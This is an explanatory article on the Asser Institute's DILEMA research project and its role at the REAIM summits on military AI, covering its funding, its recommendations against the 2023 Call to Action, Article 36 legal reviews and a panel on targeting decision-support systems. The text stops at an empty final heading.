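# The Asser Institute's DILEMA project at the REAIM summits on military AI

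## The project, the summits and the Dutch government

DILEMA, short for "Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence", was a research project at the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a centre for international and European law in The Hague. It began in September 2020 under Bérénice Boutin, a researcher in international law, and studied how armed forces can use artificial intelligence (AI) without giving up judgements that people are legally expected to make. REAIM, short for "Responsible AI in the Military Domain", is a series of summits at which governments discuss the military use of AI with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Dutch government held the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. The second was in Seoul in September 2024, and the third was in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

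Boutin's team published recommendations before the first summit, ran a panel there and ran another in Seoul. There is good evidence that the researchers took part, but much weaker evidence that they influenced what governments endorsed, even though Dutch public money paid for much of their work and Dutch ministers organised the first summit.

### Machines and rules

A decision-support system is software that analyses data to inform a military decision that a human must still act on. For example, a program might go through hours of drone video, mark a lorry as a probable ammunition carrier and pass the image to an officer, who decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over an area, detects a radar of a pre-set type and dives into it with no further order.

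An officer who has half a minute and no way to check the software's marking of a target may add very little to the decision. Marta Bo, an associate researcher on DILEMA, raised this worry in a late 2023 Guardian article on Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. The Asser Institute's *Annual report 2023* describes her concern as over-reliance on systems that can unduly influence complex human decisions.

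International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies no matter which machines a force uses. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, so it permits an attack on an ammunition lorry but not on an aid lorry. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so attacking the ammunition lorry may be unlawful while it stands beside a full apartment block. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, which could mean waiting until the lorry has left town.

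Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. In *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Manoj Harjani points out that few countries have the capacity for such reviews. Harjani adds that a general-purpose technology is much harder to define for a review than a missile.

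### DILEMA's questions and staff

The Asser Institute began in 1965 as an inter-university body and is now an independent foundation with close ties to the University of Amsterdam. In November 2019 the Dutch Research Council (NWO), the country's main public funder of science, awarded Boutin €615,000. The award was one of five in NWO's call on public values in a digital world, according to the Asser Institute's *NWO Grant awarded to the DILEMA Project* (2019). The winning proposal had a different title, "Agency and Compliance by Design in Military AI Technologies". According to Amsterdam Law School (2019), its aim was that military AI should help soldiers think and decide but never do either in their place.

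The research plan in the Asser Institute's *About the Project* starts with the question of why humans must control military technology at all. The team based its answer on human agency, which in DILEMA's use covers how people reason, perceive, set goals and decide when they work with AI. Debates on autonomous weapons more often focus on "meaningful human control", the idea that humans must keep real control over the use of force. Agency is a broader concept, because an officer may have formal control, being free to call off any strike, even though software has already determined which vehicles the officer looks at and in what order. The team was looking for these "subtle ways" in which AI can reduce human agency.

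The researchers next asked where humans must keep a role. They set out to map which forms and degrees of supervision belong to which stages and military functions. Software that schedules lorry repairs, for example, presumably needs less supervision than software that selects bombing targets. Their last question was how engineers can build systems that stay within those limits. Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer, and Zurek, a computer scientist, both worked with the project. They observe that everyone accepts that weapons with AI must comply with IHL, but many doubt that anyone can design AI to do so. Kwik and others have since proposed a computational framework meant to keep autonomous military devices within the targeting rules.

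The project drew on several disciplines to cover these questions. The Asser Institute's *Project Team* lists mostly international lawyers, among them Boutin, Magdalena Pacholska and the doctoral researchers Taylor Woodcock and Klaudia Klonowska. Sadjad Soltanzadeh worked on the ethics and philosophy of technology, and Tomasz Żurek on computer science. Two senior members also held posts close to the armed forces. Tom van Engers, a professor of legal knowledge management, was a lead scientist at TNO, the Dutch applied-research organisation, and Marten Zwanenburg held a chair in military law at the Netherlands Defence Academy.

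NWO's grant was for four years. The Asser Institute's *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)* lists the project's final dates as 1 September 2020 to 31 December 2024, so the team was still working when the second summit met.

### From a motion on weapons of mass destruction to a summit on AI

REAIM goes back to a motion in the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, on 24 April 2019. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, the MP Sven Koopmans (2019) warned that new technology was producing weapons that were cheap, easy to make and able to kill on an unprecedented scale, and that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. He wanted the government to press, with like-minded countries, for a treaty or other binding rules. The motion was about new potential weapons of mass destruction, and the cabinet later chose to bring in AI.

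In October 2020, foreign minister Stef Blok reported on the motion in a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2020), the parliamentary file on international security. Blok thought existing international law was sufficient for the time being, but announced a meeting of legal experts with the Asser Institute to look for gaps in it. The ministry would then consider how to draw political attention to the results.

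Boutin organised that meeting with the Foreign Ministry and held it online on 11 November 2020, two months into DILEMA. According to the Asser Institute's *Expert Meeting on International Regulation of Warfare and Dual-Use Technologies* (2020), the meeting considered normative gaps, where no adequate rule exists and states might need a new instrument, and interpretative gaps, where a rule exists but its application is uncertain and guidelines might be enough. The technologies under discussion included armed drones, drone swarms, malware and weapons with varying degrees of autonomy. Terry Gill, a co-applicant for the DILEMA grant, spoke on the scope and limits of Article 36, and Boutin spoke on the duty of states to make private companies respect international law. More than two years before the first summit, DILEMA's leader was therefore helping the ministry follow up the motion that led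 to REAIM. However, the turn to AI is not attributed to the meeting in any of the later letters to parliament.

In October 2021, Ben Knapen, then foreign minister, announced in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021) that the Netherlands intended to host a conference on military AI at the end of 2022. The government had already promised in September 2019 that there would be an international conference in 2020. Knapen called AI one of the most disruptive technologies, with many military uses, and wanted a concrete step towards international agreements on it. He also wanted to protect the country's technological edge and a level playing field for Dutch companies.

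On 13 December 2021, Van Ginneken proposed a motion asking the government to argue for a protocol or treaty on fully autonomous weapons at the United Nations talks (*Motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s*, 2021). The motion came two months after Knapen's announcement and was not the origin of the summit.

Those UN talks take place in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By late 2020 they had produced eleven guiding principles and a consensus that humans must be involved in some way, but no agreement on how. Their mandate covered only autonomous weapons, which left out most of what armed forces do with AI: data analysis, intelligence and surveillance, cyber defence and decision support.

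In July 2022 the foreign and defence ministers, Wopke Hoekstra and Kajsa Ollongren, gave the conference a much wider scope. Their letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022) covers the use of force and all the preparatory steps and decisions that lead to it. It also rules out any decision on autonomous weapons outside the UN convention. The ministers wanted the conference to discuss, among other things, how to ensure that AI keeps supporting humans, even in conflict. This is very close to the aim of the 2019 DILEMA proposal, but the idea was common by 2022, and the ministries may have taken it from elsewhere.

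The Dutch foreign minister hosted the summit in close cooperation with Defence, an arrangement the ministers presented as a way to weigh the risks of AI against the armed forces' need for it. South Korea's foreign minister was co-host. Harjani describes REAIM as a joint Dutch and South Korean initiative, but the Dutch letters suggest that the plan was Dutch at first. In January 2023 the ministers wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023) that they had approached South Korea, which had agreed.

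Parliament also got a weaker outcome than Koopmans had requested. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), an internal note from April of that year, treats the summit as having carried out the motion, although the summit's outcome document, the Call to Action, is not binding. Officials regarded the Call as a first step and argued that binding agreements make sense only if enough countries support them.

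### What happens at a summit

The first summit took place on 15 and 16 February 2023. According to the ministers' account in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), about 2,000 participants from more than 100 countries and 80 national delegations attended. In the plenary hall, a fictional film about AI in military operations introduced panel discussions. Elsewhere, companies demonstrated products, master's students played a "serious AI game", and universities led by Delft University of Technology held an academic forum. More than 45 breakout sessions covered subjects from drone swarms to AI in nuclear command.

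Outside organisations ran most of the breakout sessions. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, held one with academics from Leiden, Oslo, London and southern Denmark. It offered a better understanding of where forces were deploying the systems under discussion, their harm to civilians and the options for regulating them. The DILEMA panel was the same type of event. Researchers bring speakers together, an audience asks questions, and the organisers may afterwards write a report, which states do not have to agree to.

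By July 2022 the Dutch government had opened talks with 17 countries on possible political results. The Call to Action, the summit's outcome document, grew out of some eighteen months of consultations with a group of states from all regions. The ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the text also reflected conversations with business, academics and civil society, but did not name any participants. The DILEMA panel met on 15 February, the day before the Call appeared, so if the researchers contributed to its wording, their input almost certainly reached the ministries earlier, by some other route.

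### Who paid for what

NWO funded DILEMA through a call it ran with the Ministries of Foreign Affairs, Defence, Justice and Security, and the Interior, along with the municipality of The Hague. The terms in CLICKNL's *Designing for public values in a digital world* include the aim of producing knowledge "to strengthen the policy of the partners", meaning those same ministries. Applicants also needed a private party to contribute at least a tenth of the sum requested, which could be in kind. The grant was therefore intended from the outset to be useful to government, but it differed from commissioned advice because Boutin and her co-applicants wrote the proposal and won the money in open competition.

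The Ministry of Defence was also directly linked to the project, as a partner. The partners in the 2019 award were TNO, the defence company Thales Nederland, the peace organisation PAX, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the Graduate Institute in Geneva. When the project started, the Asser Institute's *DILEMA research project on military AI formally started* added the ministry, NATO's Office of Legal Affairs and an international society for military law. The institute did not specify what the ministry would do as a partner.

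The Foreign Ministry's largest documented commitment to the institute in this field was a five-year grant in 2021 for an International Arms Control Law Hub, whose work is mostly outside AI. The grant was meant to build Dutch expertise and encourage exchange between ministries, scholars and international organisations. The hub's emphasis is on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the Asser Institute's *Arms Control Law Hub*. The ministry has also funded Asser work on war crimes in Ukraine and on crimes against journalists. The ministry and the institute organised an event on the law of cyber operations together in February 2017, before either DILEMA or REAIM existed.

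ELSA Lab Defence (for "ethical, legal, societal aspects") came closest to the daily work of the armed forces. NWO funded the lab from early 2022 through a call that several ministries, including Defence, had initiated. TNO led it, and the Ministry of Defence was a member of the consortium. According to Security Delta's *Two ELSA Labs on 'Human-Centered AI for an Inclusive Society'* (2022), the lab set out to study how the ministry could stay "strategically competitive" while respecting Dutch values. It planned to develop a method for analysing and designing military AI case by case, with trials on subjects such as semi-autonomous robots.

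Boutin led the institute's share at the start and said it would build on DILEMA. Asser was to refine the method and test it in exercises, simulations and training for defence staff and policymakers. In *Research funding for ELSA Lab Defence project on military artificial intelligence* (2022), the Asser Institute also promised a platform to give stakeholders "project-based advice". By 2023 Bo and Kwik represented the institute. In November 2024 the lab and DILEMA held a joint workshop on rules of engagement, the directives on when and how a military may use force.

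Besides its Dutch funding, the institute received €263,358.72 from the European Union, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. The money was for a fellowship on responsibility for military AI, which Pacholska held alongside the DILEMA team.

No known public record shows that DILEMA had a formal advisory role on REAIM, whether through commissioned advice, a seat in the drafting of the Call to Action or an official post as adviser to either ministry. Ministers sent parliament five letters on the motion and the summit between October 2020 and June 2023. Only the first mentions the Asser Institute, for the expert meeting, and the last two mention Delft for its academic forum. The project's own list of activities on the Asser Institute site includes talks at NATO and EU meetings, expert workshops and both REAIM panels, but no government appointment. Informal advice would leave fewer traces.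 The ministries said in 2022 that they had consulted academics while planning the summit, and a researcher who had already organised a meeting with one of them would have been an obvious person to consult.

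## DILEMA's ten recommendations and the 2023 Call to Action

The *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* sets out ten recommendations and is dated January 2023. The Asser Institute published it on 8 February, a week before the summit opened. Boutin wrote it with Klonowska, Pacholska, Soltanzadeh, Woodcock and Żurek. The Statement addresses "policy-makers at the international level", although several of the recommendations are advice for companies and national armed forces.

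### What the team asked for

The team wanted international talks on regulation to cover much more than autonomous weapons, especially decision-support systems for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. It also asked governments to consider how several systems work together. If one program analyses drone video, another ranks the targets and a third assigns the aircraft, the first program's mistake about a lorry can pass through the whole chain. Klonowska (2022) had already complained on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that decision aids lacked a suitable forum. In 2025 Marta Bo and three other academics made much the same complaint to the United Nations, in a submission on the Asser Institute's website.

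Several recommendations concern design. Engineers choose a system's goals, parameters and training data long before an officer sees a lorry marked on a screen. The team wanted those choices to respect law and morality, and companies to involve end-users, legal advisers and ethicists during development. It regarded design as a stage at which people exercise agency, a concept it preferred to meaningful human control. It also advised against evaluating humans and machines by comparing them. A test may show that software recognises lorries better than an analyst does, but this reveals little about how the analyst will decide once the software has marked one. The team thought humans should keep making the decisions that require human judgement for legal or moral reasons, but it did not list those decisions.

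The law of state and individual responsibility normally comes up after something has gone wrong. The team argued that it also works beforehand, as a deterrent and a reason to build systems properly. It added that states must ensure that private companies under their jurisdiction design AI in line with humanitarian and human rights law.

DILEMA warned most strongly that algorithms that identify people as targets could seriously endanger compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions. It said humans should set precise criteria for such targets, in line with international law. The ICRC goes further on one part of the problem. Since 2021 it has sought binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and it restated this position in its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. That ban would not cover software that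 suggests human targets to an analyst, which DILEMA's recommendation does cover.

The remaining recommendations are for testing and training. The team wanted systems to be tested in experiments, simulations and exercises with soldiers before they enter active hostilities. It also wanted courses for armed forces, policymakers and developers on risks such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), however, describes the battlefield itself as having become a testing ground.

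The team relied on existing international law and did not ask for a new treaty or a ban on any type of system. Its most specific legal proposal was that AI applications used in targeting should undergo review and certification under Article 36.

### Legal review for software that is not a weapon

An Article 36 review must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when the state studies or develops the item and continues through purchase and adoption. A reviewer can reject a weapon or attach conditions, such as limiting its use to places without civilians. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the drafters left the key terms undefined, and that states and scholars have disagreed about them ever since.

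A missile fired at an ammunition lorry is clearly a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland argued in 2017 that the review should also cover a targeting sensor installed as a critical part of a missile system. But a program at headquarters that picked the lorry out of hours of video does not destroy anything itself, and a customs service might use the same program. The two governments acknowledged that it was "up for debate" what, apart from weapons, counts as a "means" of warfare.

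Klonowska had made the case for including such software well before the Statement. The Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021) announced her paper that April. She started from a 2003 definition by Justin McClelland, a British military reviewer, who counted as means of warfare any equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability, even if it is not itself a weapon. Mine-clearance vehicles fit that description. Many states also review cyber tools, which cause damage through a chain of effects. Klonowska argued that software that shapes targeting decisions belongs in the same category.

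That reasoning needs a limit, because otherwise even an army's spreadsheets would require review. Klonowska's published chapter, *Article 36* (2022), sets four conditions for review. An item must challenge the application of humanitarian law, be integral to military decision-making, significantly affect operations and contribute to critical offensive capabilities. In her blog post, Klonowska contrasted a camera that only displays video with target-recognition software that turns the video into information a commander can act on. She also gave the example of facial recognition that misidentifies certain women. If such a program is integral to targeting, its errors may lead to unlawful attacks even if a human approves every attack.

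Buchan reaches a similar result for Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. He considers it a means of warfare because it helps operators identify enemy forces, even though humans take the final decision. His definition excludes software for mapping terrain or navigating a ship. The ICRC also wants states to review decision-making software that affects how forces use weapons, but it treats such software as part of the "method" of warfare. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja accept that some military AI does not fit the treaty's categories. They recommend paying less attention to the labels and asking whether international law regulates any of the system's functions.

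State practice gives the proposal less support. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I. It reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, so it would not review a separate targeting program unless the program formed an integral part of a weapon. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The DILEMA proposal would therefore extend a procedure that most governments do not seem to have.

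Software changes after a force adopts it, which also makes the timing of reviews difficult. The team wanted "iterative monitoring and validation during deployment" alongside the legal review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, but Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. By his test, altering defensive cyber software so that it attacks an enemy's network would require a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. A targeting program that keeps learning from new data is harder to classify. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest borrowing the similar "significant changes" standard for cyber weapons, but admit that the boundary is difficult to draw in practice.

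Even a timely review may establish little. Tests can show that a system usually distinguishes fighters from civilians even when no one can explain how, and Buchan warns that such compliance may be luck. States also tend to keep their reviews secret. *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes* (2017), by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, concluded that national reviews would not be enough for autonomous weapons without a new legal obligation to ensure human control. The DILEMA team proposed wider reviews but not that obligation.

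### What governments endorsed

The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the Call to Action at the end of the summit on 16 February. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including Palestine, China and the United States. Hoekstra put the number at "more than 60 countries" in his closing speech, and news reports repeated this figure. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the text, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Israel is not on the list, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

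The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* has 25 points, most of them statements of what the endorsers recognise, note or encourage. The points closest to the DILEMA recommendations are as follows.

| Subject | DILEMA Statement | Call to Action |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All military AI, especially decision support | "A wide range of applications"; AI that can "shape and impact decision making" |
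| Applicable law | Humanitarian and human rights law, from design onwards | International legal obligations in general; lawful handling of data |
| Responsibility | Duties of states, including for companies; individual responsibility | Humans "responsible and accountable for decisions" |
| Human judgement | No delegation of decisions that require it | "Appropriate safeguards and human oversight" |
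| People as targets | Precise criteria set by humans | No equivalent |
| Testing | Experiments, simulations and exercises before combat | Warning about adoption without sufficient testing |
| Legal review | Article 36 review of AI used in targeting | No equivalent |
| Training | Armed forces, policymakers and developers | Military users; general research and courses |

The two texts are closest on scope and training. Both cover much more than autonomous weapons, and both warn that soldiers may rely on AI without understanding its limits. The Call also covers topics that DILEMA's recommendations omit, such as the needs of developing countries and rules for how armed forces share, archive and delete data.

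The governments were much more cautious than the researchers on testing. The Call warns of "inadvertent harm" from premature adoption, but the same sentence first warns that adopting AI too slowly may bring a military disadvantage, so a defence ministry could cite it as a reason to wait or to buy. The Call is also softer on companies. The DILEMA team wanted states to ensure that firms comply with the law, whereas the Call asks firms to promote responsible use and share good practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

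The Call differs most from the recommendations in what it omits. Neither its introduction nor its 25 points mention weapons, targeting, legal review or, by name, humanitarian law. On the same day, the United States, a major endorser of the Call, issued its own Political Declaration on military AI, whose twelve guidelines include legal reviews. American reluctance about Article 36 therefore may not explain why the Call omits them. The United States was willing to put reviews in a political document, though not necessarily reviews of targeting software.

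### The campaigners' objection

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised both documents. Its *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) called them "vague and incoherent visions" that resisted growing momentum towards binding rules. It also objected that the organisers had presented them at the closing ceremony, when participants could no longer discuss them properly. A week later, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, according to the Arms Control Association's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*.

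Other critics told Reuters that the Call was not legally binding and did not address weapons that could kill without human intervention, or the risk that AI might escalate a conflict, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The Call does omit such weapons. Its introduction lists unintended escalation among worldwide concerns, but none of its 25 points contains a measure against it.

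The organisers did not claim to have agreed on arms control. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) described AI as "much more about risk management" and the conference as the start of a long process, with a Global Commission to take up the open questions. The Call to Action did not address autonomous weapons because Dutch ministers had decided in 2022 to leave that subject to the UN talks. This is a reasonable defence of the missing ban, since a rival process might have weakened those talks. But the UN talks did not cover decision-support systems, so the ministers' decision does not explain why the Call to Action has no rule for them.

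Just Security found the Call "relatively unspecific" but saw political value in getting so many states, including China, to keep the subject on the international agenda. *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (Opinio Juris, 2023) was more sceptical, because participants at the summit agreed that responsibility mattered without agreeing on what it meant. Some of the same criticism applies to the DILEMA Statement, because its call to keep certain decisions with humans is of limited use to an officer until someone specifies which ones.

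### Why the overlap is weak evidence of influence

The Statement came out eight days before the Call, after the Dutch government had consulted other states, so it is very unlikely to have changed the Call much. But the team's ideas had been public for longer. A Dutch official could have read Klonowska's paper in 2021, or her post on the ICRC's blog in January 2022, more than a year before the summit.

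But others had also put forward the ideas that appear in both texts. In 2019, the ICRC published a paper on a human-centred approach to AI in armed conflict. The United States adopted ethical principles for all military uses of AI in February 2020, and NATO's allies agreed on theirs in 2021. Stop Killer Robots, which focuses on autonomous weapons, has also asked governments to address other military AI that threatens safety and rights. The Call's language on human responsibility or its wide scope could have come from any of these. The Call omits the proposals that would point more clearly to the DILEMA team, such as Article 36 review for targeting software and the concept of human agency.

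The Call names no contributors and cites no studies. According to Just Security, the Dutch government prepared the substance of the summit through regional consultations with states, exchanges with industry and then an interdisciplinary expert workshop. The workshop would have been a natural place for the DILEMA team to contribute, but Just Security's account does not mention the project or list who attended. Drafts of the Call showing the researchers' comments and the changes that followed would be much better evidence of DILEMA's influence than similarities between the finished texts.

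## The Hague panel on decision-support systems, February 2023

On 15 February 2023, the first day of the summit, DILEMA held a public panel on decision-support systems, a main concern of its Statement. Woodcock (2023) recorded the discussion in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, a 14-page report that the Asser Institute published in May. Woodcock counted 35 breakout sessions at the summit, fewer than the Dutch ministers did.

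Boutin moderated. Neil Davison advised the ICRC's legal division on weapons and the conduct of hostilities. Jurriaan van Diggelen led ELSA Lab Defence and worked at TNO, where he studied how soldiers and machines work together. Gregor Pavlin was a senior scientist at Thales Nederland, and Klonowska spoke for the Asser Institute. TNO and Thales were both DILEMA partners. No one on the panel represented a government or an armed force.

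The panel took its main question from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, whose 2019 guiding principles refer to the "quality and extent of human-machine interaction". This interaction is how people and a system inform and influence each other during design, testing and use. The speakers discussed what interaction would be good enough for decision support to comply with humanitarian law. In the Asser Institute's *Panel Discussion on DSS and HMI at REAIM Summit* (2023), the organisers took it as given that such software can erode human control, so the speakers' agreement that there was a problem is less informative than their disagreements.

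### Deciding, describing and recommending

Klonowska began by distinguishing decision-making systems from decision-support systems. A decision-making system, such as the software inside a weapon, can take the process from data to the use of force by itself, and it still counts as one when a human supervises it. A decision-support system performs only one step in a process that a human has to complete. A program that recognises ammunition lorries would be part of a decision-making system inside a circling munition, but it would be decision support on an analyst's screen, however little the analyst adds to the decision.

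Pavlin divided the software's work into two phases. In the first, it improves the user's picture of the situation, for example by detecting objects in satellite images. It might report that "there is probably an ammunition lorry at this crossroads". In the second, it reasons about possible actions and suggests some, such as "hit the lorry with this drone before it reaches the town". Pavlin said that the first phase is much easier for current systems, and that people further along the chain can still catch errors in it. When a machine selects the action, people have much less opportunity to catch its errors.

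Van Diggelen added that a system can present only the action its algorithm scores highest or set out the pros and cons of several, and that the second approach helps the user stay critical and notice mistakes. Van Diggelen also wanted to keep software out of moral trade-offs. Software might calculate the danger to troops and the likely success of a mission, but the commander should decide how much danger the mission is worth.

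### Agency or control

Klonowska raised three objections to "meaningful human control" as a standard for military AI beyond autonomous weapons. The word "control" places the human above the machine and implies that people can control its algorithmic processes. The phrase also suggests that an officer judges the situation independently, although the software has already shaped what the officer knows and no one can fully separate the officer's influence from the software's. Finally, it treats control as a yes-or-no question, as if designers could guarantee it by meeting a list of conditions. Klonowska said that a user with one hour to decide will work with the system very differently from a user with five.

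Davison thought a focus on human control was critical because it anchors the discussion in the legal and ethical duties people have in war. He said "human-centred AI" or "human agency" could serve the same purpose. For decision support, he wanted users to cross-check the output against other information, know the system's limits from testing, and have both time to deliberate and the facts that the law requires them to consider. Otherwise, the human might become a spectator or a "rubber stamp" in decisions to end someone's life.

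Davison's and Klonowska's positions are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Davison's conditions are mostly matters of degree, which partly answers the complaint about yes-or-no thinking. Klonowska's account better describes how software steers its users, but it raises a legal difficulty that the panel did not resolve. If no one can separate the human's contribution from the machine's, it is harder to say what an officer who approved an unlawful strike did wrong. Woodcock continues this line of thought in a doctoral thesis for DILEMA, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), arguing that people may keep the capacity to make targeting decisions while the technology shapes the choices open to them.

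Van Diggelen compared an AI system to a new employee, whom a manager trusts with more freedom after a few successful assignments. The comparison works well for a task such as scheduling lorry repairs, where mistakes soon become obvious. It is less reassuring for targeting because, as Klonowska later told the University of Amsterdam (2026), in war it takes time to find out whether a system is making mistakes.

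### Judgement, speed and bias

Davison named three risks for compliance with humanitarian law, one of which was the loss of human judgement. Software may detect a weapon in someone's hands or the shape of a tank, but this is only a technical proxy. Whether attacking that person or tank is lawful at that moment depends on the person's behaviour, the presence of civilians and many other facts. The danger is that users treat the detection as the legal decision.

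Another issue was speed. Armed forces expect faster decisions to bring a military advantage, and Davison asked whether they also help to protect civilians. He wondered whether humanitarian law in effect "sets a speed limit", since it requires human judgement, which takes time. The law does not specify a numerical limit, and any limit would presumably vary. An officer may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile but hours to decide whether to attack a building.

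The last risk was bias, together with a lack of transparency. Davison mentioned the practice of targeting men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area. This is not a lawful basis for an attack, so an algorithm that learns the pattern has encoded an unlawful practice. Pavlin pointed out that human decision-makers have biases too. A widely used program, however, can repeat the same error everywhere, not just in one analyst's cases. Woodcock told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that AI reproduces mistakes systematically and in a way that is hard to contest.

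Woodcock developed the point about judgement in *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024), which concludes that software is not fit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so a commander has to judge each attack in its own circumstances. A machine-learning model instead compares the attack with statistical patterns in its training data. The decision also involves a moral judgement about the value of human life.

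Software that only supplies information can distort the same decision less visibly. For example, a program might estimate how many civilians are in a street. If the street is unlike those in its training data, the estimate may be wrong, and the commander may be unable to find out why the program produced it.

Woodcock acknowledges that some lawyers think programmers may eventually be able to build proportionality criteria into weapons. The objection about context could weaken as models improve, because it concerns what software can take into account. The moral objection would remain, because a commander with a perfect forecast of ten civilian deaths would still have to judge whether destroying the lorry justified them.

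### Why a high accuracy rate can mislead

Klonowska asked what level of accuracy would be sufficient, and whether the comparison should be with "a human with a gun" or something else. A single percentage cannot settle this. In an invented example, a program scans 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters. It detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, so it flags 90 fighters and 990 other people.

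| Invented example | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other people | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The program classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But only 90 of the 1,080 people it flags, or one in twelve, are fighters. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because non-fighters outnumber fighters 99 to 1. For the same reason, a program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate, even though it would find no fighters.

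The result also depends on where the force uses the program. If half of the 10,000 people were fighters, the same error rates would produce 4,500 correct flags and 500 false ones. The program's results in a trial on such a group would look excellent but reveal little about how it would do in a city. An analyst who spent five minutes checking each of the 1,080 flags in the first case would need 90 hours. At 20 seconds each, the analyst would need six hours but would probably catch fewer mistakes.

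Klonowska also asked whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. They are legally different. Collateral damage is the incidental harm that a commander must weigh before an attack under the proportionality rule. A civilian whom the program has wrongly flagged as a fighter is the target, so would not count as a civilian in that calculation. Woodcock explained in the 2026 interview that such a mistake is typically lawful if the decision was reasonable given the information reasonably available. She warned that because commanders cannot foresee particular errors in an opaque system, those errors may come to count as reasonable.

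A program can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Woodcock gave the example of one that distinguished wolves from dogs very successfully but turned out to be using only the snow in the background.

### Testing people and machines together

An audience member asked how to test systems that both describe a situation and recommend courses of action, such as Gotham, made by the American company Palantir. The questioner wondered whether testers should also examine the operators, and perhaps introduce a "human-machine certification" covering whether operators understand how the system normally behaves and how it fails.

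Van Diggelen said that testers can measure how people interact with a system and learn to work with it over time. But testers must choose situations in advance without knowing which new ones will arise, so they cannot reach the high confidence that is normal for other technology. Pavlin gave the example of a requirement that a system be correct in 99.9% of cases. To show this properly, testers would have to try the system in almost all possible situations. That may be manageable for some recognition tasks, but is a huge undertaking for software that has to predict the consequences of different actions.

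### Shared standards or new rules

Pavlin doubted that rules could guarantee ethical machines, because he thought they always have loopholes and might block development. He wanted a standardised way of analysing each application, instead of new regulations, that engineers, users, lawyers and ethicists could all understand. His model was aviation, where equipment makers, airlines and authorities discuss the same problems in the same terms. Aviation is an awkward model for avoiding rules, since it depends on certification. Pavlin also told the audience that testing is easier in aviation because engineers can calculate in advance how a system will behave, which the statistical methods of AI do not allow. He did accept that some technologies might need legal regulation.

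Davison would start with existing humanitarian law because it already constrains any technology armed forces use. He repeated the ICRC's position that states need new international rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on unpredictable systems, but left open whether decision support would need specific rules as well. Klonowska preferred to extend an existing duty and repeated the team's proposal for Article 36 review of software critical to targeting. Van Diggelen also liked the comparison with aviation, but for a different reason: safety there has required continuous work on training, aircraft and infrastructure, and no single regulation solved the problem.

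An audience member asked whether a force should adopt "adjustable ethics" against an opponent with different standards. Davison rejected the idea, pointing out that all states are party to the Geneva Conventions. Klonowska added that the drafters had deliberately left commanders some discretion, so the rules can adapt to new circumstances without being abandoned.

Woodcock's report ends with seven take-aways, including that AI may support legal and ethical decisions but humans must make them. The list does not mention new rules, Article 36 or Pavlin's shared standards, so it does not show that the speakers disagreed.

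### Later use in Gaza and Iran

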